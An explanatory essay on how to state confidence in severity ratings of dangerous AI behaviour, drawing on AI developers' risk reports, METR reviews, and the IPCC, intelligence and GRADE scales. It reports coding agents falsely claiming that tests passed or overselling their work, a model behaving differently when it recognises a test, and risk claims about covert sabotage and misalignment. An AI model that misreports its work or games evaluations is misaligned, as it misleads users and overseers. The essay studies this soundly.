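# How to state confidence in severity ratings of dangerous AI behaviour

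## What a severity rating says and what can be uncertain in it

A severity rating is a published judgement of how dangerous an AI system's behaviour or capability is. AI developers issue these ratings when they release a model, and outside evaluators and government bodies issue them too. Most ratings are words, such as "low" for a risk, "very unlikely" for an outcome or "severe" for an incident. A reader cannot tell from the word alone whether a "low" rests on thousands of sessions or on an afternoon of testing and an educated guess. Stating confidence in a rating means telling the reader what it rests on, which requires knowing exactly what the assessor is unsure of.

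### Severity, likelihood, risk and confidence

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Assessors usually rate it on an ordered scale because different harms lack a common unit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that euros can measure damage to property but are a poor measure of harm to freedom of expression, though a court can still rank one interference with rights as more serious than another. *Likelihood* is the probability that a stated event occurs within a stated time and setting.

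*Risk* combines severity and likelihood. That definition appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe as the root of many product-safety standards, and EU legislators put nearly the same words into Article 3(2) of the AI Act. The Act leaves open how to do the combining. The simplest way is to multiply and add up:

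$$\text{expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Here $E$ ranges over the possible harmful events, and $P(E)$ and $s(E)$ are the probability and severity of each. Under this formula, a harm of 1,000 units with a probability of one in a thousand counts the same as a certain harm of one unit, so "low risk" can describe either an unlikely but disastrous harm or a certain but minor one. Gasiola and colleagues think the formula fits the Act poorly, because they read the Act as putting severity first. Their example is the ban, with exceptions, on police use of real-time biometric identification in public places. Legislators imposed it because the practice intrudes so deeply on people's rights, without weighing how probable the harm was.

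*Confidence* is how well founded a judgment is, given the quality, amount and agreement of the evidence. It differs from likelihood, because an assessor can be highly confident that an event is unlikely, or put its likelihood at 50% with almost no evidence. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, describe how an evaluator might convey confidence. The evaluator could say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance, and add whether the knowledge behind that range is strong, moderate or weak. Careful work on scarce data would still be graded weak, because the grade describes the evidence rather than the assessor's skill.

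### Behaviour, capability and forecast

An assessor may be rating something an agent did, something it could do, or damage it will lead to. These three kinds of rating need quite different evidence.

A rating of *observed behaviour* is a claim about what happened, based on a record. For example, in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a language model applied a written rubric to 8,600 logged sessions with coding agents. Among other things, it looked for "overselling", in which the agent describes its work to a user more favourably than the log supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions. The study counted a case as severe if it had serious consequences or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. In one session, a tool for questioning the user returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent responded by recording product decisions that the user had never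 made. The damage was slight, a planning document that the agent withdrew once the user objected, but the case still counted as severe because of the conduct. Conduct is reasonable to grade, but a "severe" rating in this study doesn't necessarily mean that the harm was severe.

*Capability* is what a system could do if somebody asked it to or if circumstances allowed. The evidence comes mostly from tests. Developers often promise stronger safeguards at particular levels of capability, known as capability thresholds. Touzet and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A test score is one input to an estimate of risk, which also needs to account for who would use the capability, against what target and by what route.

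An assessor who gives a *forecast of harm* makes a claim about the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts from 272 experts, who gave ratings and reasons over three rounds and could revise them after reading those of their peers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

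Confidence in one of these does not justify confidence in the others. Someone can be nearly certain that an agent misreported its work and have very little idea whether anyone will lose money because of it.

### An invented case: the tests that never ran

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands for a software developer and then writes a short report on what it did. It is also supposed to run the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code still works. In a trial of 200 sessions, an assessor finds six in which the agent reported that the tests had passed, although the log has no record of it running them. The assessor must rate this behaviour on a five-level scale: negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic.

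The case and its numbers are made up, but real agents do misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents. In 37.24% of them they found at least one false or unsupported claim. (That figure takes in every sort of misstatement, down to a wrong count of files, so it is no estimate of how often agents invent test results.)

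An assessor inclined to write "minor" can first ask whether the six cases happened as described. A log can be incomplete, or the agent may have run a narrower check and described it too generously. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service, saw the test pass, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. The agent's report was misleading, but it had not invented the test. Some cases are never settled. Yang and colleagues started from 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong or unsupported, and for 56 of them the surviving records still did not establish the state of the work. The rules of evidence also vary. Yang and colleagues did not accept the absence of a test as sufficient proof of an unfaithful claim, whereas the Transluce rubric allowed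 the lack of a record in the log to count against an agent that claimed to have verified something. An assessor who switched rules might therefore count more or fewer than six cases.

*How often* it happens depends on which event one chooses to count. Gasiola and colleagues point out that harm from a single interaction can be improbable while harm from some interaction during a year is close to certain. The same agent's false reports can therefore be both "rare" per session and "almost certain" over many sessions. Six false reports in 200 sessions is a rate of 3% per session. If that is the true rate and sessions are independent, a developer who runs 100 sessions has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.97^{100}$) of getting at least one false report.

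Published rates also depend on what is counted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer visibly objected to or corrected what an agent had done. This rate differs from Yang's 37.24% and Transluce's 1.8% mostly because the denominators and definitions differ. Yang's is the share of reports with any unsupported claim, and Transluce's is the share of sessions with a severe one.

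Some of the uncertainty about frequency comes from randomness, which risk scientists call aleatory uncertainty. Even an assessor who knew the true rate was 3% could not tell which session would bring the next false report. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true rate. Wilson and colleagues stress that more knowledge can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but that the randomness never fully goes away.

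Another uncertainty is *whether the trial resembles real use*. The company's 200 sessions may have involved tidy projects with quick tests, while customers have slow test suites that break for unrelated reasons and give an agent more reason to skip them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared the automated grader of a popular coding benchmark with the judgment of software project maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected many of the code changes that passed, so a score of 60% on such a benchmark does not mean that the model can resolve 60% of real problems.

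Being tested sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios because its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown many clear signs of recognising them as tests. The company wrote that it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Similarly, an agent that runs every test when it suspects an evaluation would look better in the invented trial than in ordinary use.

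*How much harm would follow* is usually the hardest part to judge, since it depends on things outside the agent. In an example from the Transluce rubric that nearly matches the invented case, a false claim that tests pass is less severe when the change is a typo fix in a documentation file than when it is a change to login code that then goes live. Transluce also found that session logs often contain too little information to judge this, because without the full codebase nobody can tell how much a skipped test mattered.

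In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes Tang and colleagues identified, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07%, or eleven episodes, did damage that was hard to reverse. On those numbers a rating of "minor" looks fair, and may even be too high. But the episodes cover every kind of failure, from misread instructions to faulty code, and the data include only those where a developer pushed back. The count therefore omits false test reports that nobody catches, which are the kind most likely to reach customers. Among episodes with a logged resolution, 91.49% required the developer to correct the agent. Tang and colleagues doubt that such close supervision will scale as people leave agents to work alone for longer. There is even less data on AI harms in general. According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer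 Weekly, systematic evidence on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks.

This doubt can also affect the rating more than doubt about frequency. The rating may stay at "minor" whether the true rate is 2% or 5%, but it could rise a level or two if customers let the agent release code to live systems without review.

Finally, it can be uncertain *where one level ends and the next begins*. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts also runs from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" financial harm means losses of $1 million to $100 million, "severe" means $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" means more than $100 billion. As printed, the scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The same level may also not represent equal severity across different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in,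 which they rate as equivalent to more than one million deaths, might belong nearer to 100 million. Their scale had to cover risks to the whole world, so if it were applied to a single company's coding agent, a wasted afternoon and a $500,000 outage would both fall somewhere below "substantial", though the company would surely care about the difference.

The invented scale also doesn't specify whether a level applies to one false report or to all the false reports in a year. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the agent and still assign different levels. More testing would not resolve this disagreement, because the assessors need to decide which of the two the level covers.

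### Who reads the rating

Executives at the company read it to decide whether to release the agent, delay it or change it first, for example by having the software attach the test log to every report. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed a risk report card for such decisions, to be weighed alongside other evidence and the organisation's criteria for acceptable risk. Executives need to know which kind of doubt applies to the rating "minor", because another month of trials could make the 3% figure more precise but would do little to clarify an ill-defined scale.

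A regulator has to decide what the law requires of the company. Under the AI Act, a system's risk class determines whether it is prohibited, subject to mandatory requirements or largely left alone, and the provider does some of the assessment itself. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking". A provider could assign zero probability to any harm it has never observed, then deliberately collect very little data. A regulator who sees only the resulting "low" rating cannot detect this. Touzet and colleagues propose that independent experts audit developers' risk estimates and that regulators compare the results with preset limits on tolerable risk.

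Members of the public also read ratings, mostly secondhand, to decide whether to use a product and how much to trust it. A developer who learns that the agent sometimes invents test results can rerun the tests in a few minutes, but the customers of a bank that runs the resulting code can't. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and people affected by AI systems the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governments.

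## How AI developers and outside reviewers state confidence now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published reports on the catastrophic risks of its models since October 2025. The verdict in each is a short phrase such as "very low". METR has reviewed several of the reports. Readers can compare Anthropic's reports to see how the wording changed over ten months and how much of the underlying reasoning it conveyed.

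### From "very low" to "low"

The first report, a pilot, covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic assessed the risk that these models would take misaligned actions on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. (An action is misaligned, roughly, if a reasonable person who fully understood what the model was doing would object to it.) It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the pilot's full text, Anthropic (2025) also graded the evidence, some of which it thought gave "strong reassurance" and some "less reassurance". Those grades are a simple statement of confidence, separate from the risk rating.

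METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives Anthropic's rating as "very low but not negligible", leaving out the word "fully". It explains the phrase by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a catastrophe. "Significant" is no more exact than "very low", so a reader still can't tell whether the company meant one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

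In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a broader report on several kinds of catastrophic risk, which rated the risk from misalignment "very low". METR reviewed the February 11 version of the sabotage report, then wrote a second review of a revised version it received on March 3. METR (2026) added that it would publish another review if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinions. An outside endorsement of a rating therefore applies to a particular dated version, and anyone who quotes it needs to check which one.

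Anthropic published a separate report in April on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This doesn't show how much higher the risk is. If "very low" meant anything below one in a thousand, the risk could have risen five-hundredfold, from one in a million to one in two thousand, and the rating would still have been correct.

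Three days after the report's date, Anthropic also narrowed the scope of some of its claims. It had written that it would need to work faster on mitigations to keep risks low. According to the April 10 changelog, the risks discussed in the amended paragraphs are those from failure modes similar to the ones found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". The changelog lists no change to the rating, so a reader who compared only the headline phrases before and after would have missed the narrower scope.

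In August, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The new rating appears in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to July 15 and deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2 that the company does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic had cited.

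The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's view that its earlier arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic chose "low" out of caution, "due to increased uncertainty". Mowshowitz also points out that the argument about misalignment does not directly deal with cybersecurity. The incidents therefore made Anthropic less confident in the whole argument without disproving a particular step, and the company adjusted its rating to match.

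A reader who sees "very low" become "low" will probably conclude that the models have become more dangerous. Axios did, reporting that the risks of the most serious harms were still low but "not as low as the last time". This reading has some justification, since an assessor who is less sure that a risk is tiny may reasonably treat it as larger, though whether doubt should change the rating at all is open to dispute. But readers can't tell from the word "low" alone whether the company had found new danger or had lost some trust in its old reasoning.

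Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic stated its confidence separately, which is much clearer. Axios quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" for Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect increases in capability. Readers can see that confidence fell and why, and can infer that running more of the same tests would not restore it.

Anthropic also reworded two capability thresholds in its August report, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and he worries that this leaves out other routes to a weapon. He also notes that Anthropic used the report to revise its February rating of one risk from "very low" to "low". A plot of the published ratings over time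 would therefore mix ratings made under different definitions and include at least one that Anthropic has since changed.

### The phrases inside the August report

Anthropic reached its August rating for misalignment through eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. Several terms need explaining before the claims make sense:

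- *Covert capabilities* are abilities to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence.
- *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it.
- *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.
- Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it likely exists, and *severe* if it could contribute to one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe.

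The table gives the main grades, in the wording of Anthropic.

| Claim | Subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | "very unlikely" |
| 3.1 | The same, judging by experience with earlier models | "unlikely" |
| 3.2 | The same, judging by experiments with deliberately harmful training | "somewhat unlikely" |
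| 3.3 | The same, judging by how Anthropic trained these models | "somewhat unlikely" |
| 3.4 | The same, judging by the alignment assessment | "unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | "low" |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment | "likely to be mitigated" |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
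| 7 | The list of threats | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | "low" |

The words have an order, from "somewhat unlikely" (the weakest) to "unlikely" to "very unlikely". They also describe different things. "Low" describes an amount of expected harm, "unlikely" describes the chance that a model has some trait, and "likely to be mitigated" describes the chance that somebody or something prevents the damage. Anthropic combines them into one verdict, partly by treating risk as a product of such terms, but words like "low" and "somewhat likely" cannot be multiplied.

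Claim 3 is rated "very unlikely" on the combined strength of four supporting claims, none of which is rated that strongly alone. Several independent pieces of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but these are not fully independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not hide their misalignment, which is Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and it rates strong covert capabilities as only "unlikely". The two ratings are consistent, because a model could have covert capabilities and still be well behaved. But a reader cannot tell from the wording how much confidence in Claim 3 would remain if Claim 1 were false.

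Mowshowitz seems to have found a real inconsistency. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", then the overall risk, which includes it, can't be "very low". If so, the final rating of "low" was the lowest that Anthropic's own claims allowed, and reaching it took no extra caution. Anthropic's position would be consistent if "low" meant a different amount of risk in Claim 8 than in the overall rating, but then the same word would have two meanings in one argument.

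The report has a section of definitions, which Mowshowitz welcomed and went through term by term. The terms he discusses all describe kinds of misalignment and harm, and none is a risk level or a likelihood word. He doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have any strict definition, so he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". The claims contain no percentages, so readers must decide for themselves what "very unlikely" means, and people interpret such phrases very differently.

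One claim does come with a separate statement of confidence. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Claim 4 is that expected harm is low, "with less confidence than Claim 3". This lets Anthropic keep the grade it thinks most accurate and still warn the reader that the grade is less certain, which makes sense for a kind of misalignment that tests can miss. But Claim 3 has no stated level of confidence, so the reader can't tell how confident Anthropic is in Claim 4.

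Anthropic gave no figure for risks from automated research, explaining that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It said only that very large impacts are "at least plausible" if AI becomes able to do nearly everything that people do to advance research in key fields.

Anthropic does give numbers in the report when it measures capability. One test measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85%. The 85% is a judgment, and someone could argue for 70%, but outsiders can compare the score with the threshold and check in the next report whether the gap has closed. They can't make that comparison when a risk goes from "very low" to "low".

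### Other developers and the European code

OpenAI mainly rates capabilities. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in an area if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework attaches no probability to either capability level.

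OpenAI expresses doubt mostly by saying what it cannot rule out. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

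"Cannot rule out" has an advantage over "low" because it makes clear that the developer assumes the worse level until the evidence excludes it. However, the same phrase would fit both a model that came very close to the threshold in thorough tests and a model that nobody had tested much. The first case calls for further safeguards, and the second for further testing.

Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In its 2025 model cards, the company stated whether a model had reached such a level and whether it had reached a lower "alert threshold". The lower threshold allows for error in the tests. A model that crosses it may still be short of the dangerous level, but is close enough that the company should reassess it.

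These ratings are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they describe capability rather than risk. The same model could correctly be rated "High" for capability and "low" for risk. A company that gives no "Critical" rating is not necessarily more confident that its model is safe than a company that writes "very low".

European rules let developers state risk without numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and they can express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The code's examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix that pairs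 a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A developer that writes only "low" would therefore seem to satisfy the rule on format, though it would still have to show how it arrived at that rating.

### Reviewers who accept the rating and dispute the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have mostly endorsed the headline rating. Their criticism concerns how well Anthropic supported it.

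The clearest example is a May 2026 review of the February report's section on the risk that AI automates research and development. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and there were problems with how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

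METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's unanswered question as a "no". The survey was small enough for this error to matter, and it made the result look more reassuring than it was. METR's other objection was that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The evaluations are stronger evidence, since an absence of public reports is weak evidence about work that companies do in private. A reader told only that METR agreed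 with "very low" would not know that METR thought Anthropic had not established it.

METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers and different framing, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. These proposals would affect confidence in the rating more than the rating itself. If Anthropic adopted all of them and got the same results, the rating would remain "very low" but be much better supported.

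METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR had seen: a version of an earlier report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, which helps readers separate the parts of the review that anyone can check from the parts that require trust in METR.

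METR's next review, in October 2026, drew on much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

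That agreement deserves less weight than METR's agreement in May. Reviewers who have only a document can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover that a test went wrong or a log was incomplete unless the document mentions it. METR returned to the report's section on automated research in November with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again endorsed "low", but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

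### Can anyone check a rating like "low"?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that for the most part nobody can verify AI developers' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Many in the industry wanted outside evaluators to verify developers' safety claims when she wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that these claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control.

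Outcomes are unlikely to show in time that a rating of "low" was wrong. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of one in ten thousand or one in five. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the rating, but would come too late to be useful. Cotra's proposal concentrates instead on the evidence behind the rating. She proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses about the risk rather than try to confirm or refute a developer's claims, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could make the difficult judgments themselves.

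Cotra expects three benefits from openness. Developers would learn about one another's methods in enough detail to copy them, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict might be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone knowing. Cotra admits that full openness is out of reach. In its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, METR described its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code.

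Her argument applies to numbers almost as much as to words. If Anthropic replaced "low" with "0.5%" and published nothing else, outsiders would be no better able to tell whether the rating was right. But when two people disagree about a rating, figures from both would let them see how far apart they are. Mowshowitz, for example, is inclined to call the risk from misalignment "medium" where Anthropic calls it "low". Part of that dispute is about facts, since he rejects several of the company's arguments, but the rest may only be about where "medium" begins.

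There is still a reasonable case for rating in words. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a likelihood for the risks from automated research, so a single figure would have been either one group's estimate or an average that nobody held. Cotra herself writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. An exact percentage would therefore suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But this objection is stronger against a single figure than against a range. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a wide range together with a grade for the knowledge behind it, which would let an assessor use numbers without implying false precision.

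Ratings in words are also easier to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers explain that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A developer can publish a rating of "low" without revealing such information, so it can at least warn the public.

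Readers of that assessment have less reason to be confident in its conclusion because they can't see most of what persuaded the reviewers. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter either. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. For the October assessment, METR instead published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so that readers would know roughly what was missing.

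## Separating severity, likelihood and confidence

An assessor who has finished testing must decide whether to publish one label or separate statements. For the invented coding agent, the label would be "minor". The assessor could instead state that the agent falsely reports passing tests in about 3% of sessions, that most of these reports would waste at most an afternoon of a developer's time, and that the evidence is fairly good for the first claim but limited for the second. The label is quicker to read and fits in a headline, but separate statements let a later assessor correct one without revisiting the others.

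Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical researchers faced this choice long before AI developers did. Nearly all the evidence on how well separation works comes from their fields, so applying it to AI ratings requires some extrapolation.

### Two scales in intelligence, climate science and medicine

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a badly flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress later required evaluators to check how analysts express uncertainty, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, wrote the requirement into its rules for analysts, a directive known as ICD 203.

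ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) has analysts describe the likelihood of an event on a seven-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Confidence is separate and concerns the basis for the judgment, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, name signs that would change it. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is not allowed. ODNI gives a numeric range for every likelihood word but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

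The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, breaks confidence down further. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask report authors to first grade evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Report authors then use these grades to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the grades into a confidence level, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, report authors give only the two grades.

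IPCC authors add a likelihood only if they can put a probability on the finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Authors may leave confidence unstated if it is high or very high, so a "very unlikely" without a confidence level in an IPCC report implies that the evidence is good. Readers of Anthropic's August report have no such convention for interpreting the same phrase.

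Writers of medical guidelines use a system called GRADE, which separates the size of a treatment's effect from certainty about that effect. A drug can therefore have a large estimated effect with very low certainty. Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome, such as deaths or side effects. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies had design flaws, conflicting results or too little data, or covered different patients or treatments from those in question. They also lower it if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

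GRADE is useful to AI assessors mainly because each reduction in confidence comes with a reason. A reviewer of the invented trial would probably lower their confidence in the 3% figure twice, because there were only six cases and because the company's tidy projects may not resemble its customers'. A reader who saw only "moderate confidence" would not learn either reason.

### Whether people keep the scales apart

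People often don't distinguish likelihood from confidence. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites an earlier study in which US analysts used probability words to express their confidence in their conclusions.

ODNI's rule about separate sentences did not end the confusion. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which uses information up to April 2019, traces the rule to complaints from senior officials who could not follow statements that mixed the two scales. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper attributes the confusion to factors, such as the quality of sources, that affect both judgments.

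The paper also calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but that analysts have low confidence in this. Yet George W. Bush received similar advice in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, had no doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but could say so only "with low confidence" because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required an imminent threat, which such weak evidence could hardly establish. Combining certainty with low confidence makes sense if an analyst's certainty comes mostly from prior assumptions.

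"Confidence" has several meanings. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions a reasonable person could hold, and how far new information would be likely to change the judgment. In one of their experiments, each of these separately influenced how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, inexperienced forecasters recruited online consistently told them apart, so people seem able to make these distinctions when asked about each one directly. An AI developer that is "less confident" in a rating could therefore say whether its tests have become less reliable, whether its staff disagree, or whether next month's results might change the rating.

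Even expert readers have more difficulty when a likelihood term and a confidence level appear together. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked scientists contributing to IPCC reports for the probability range behind phrases such as "very unlikely" with "medium confidence". Under the IPCC's rules, the confidence level should not alter the probability. But when it dropped from high to medium, the scientists moved both ends of their ranges towards 50%. The share of ranges that fell inside the official one dropped from 42% to 20% for "very unlikely" and from 50% to 18% for "likely". The scientists also gave wider ranges at medium confidence, which are less likely to fit inside the official one. If readers of AI reports behave the same way, they will take "very unlikely, with medium confidence" to mean a larger risk than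 "very unlikely, with high confidence".

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn of evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest one probability for a lost file and another for a pandemic.

### What a risk matrix loses

Many organisations deliberately combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Each cell typically also has a colour or a label such as "medium", and busy readers may notice only that.

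The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. To see both problems, suppose a company divides likelihood at 10% and 50% a year, and severity at losses of $100,000 and $1 million. It labels the middle cell "medium" and the cell for the same severity but a likelihood below 10% "low".

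| Failure | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | $110,000 | medium | $12,100 |
| B | 9% | $990,000 | low | $89,100 |
| C | 49% | $990,000 | medium | $485,100 |

Failures A and C have the same rating, although C's expected loss is 40 times A's. B is rated below A, although B's expected loss is seven times A's. Narrower categories would reduce these errors but not remove them.

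Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. They can then rank risks less accurately than chance. Coding agent failures seem to fit this pattern, since most of those Tang and colleagues counted were mild and very few did lasting damage.

A company can preserve more information by publishing a risk's severity and likelihood ratings along with its colour, but this still doesn't show how confident the assessor is. An assessor whose evidence is compatible with four different cells has to pick one, and a "medium" chosen this way looks the same as a "medium" based on years of data.

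### Spreading probability over severity levels

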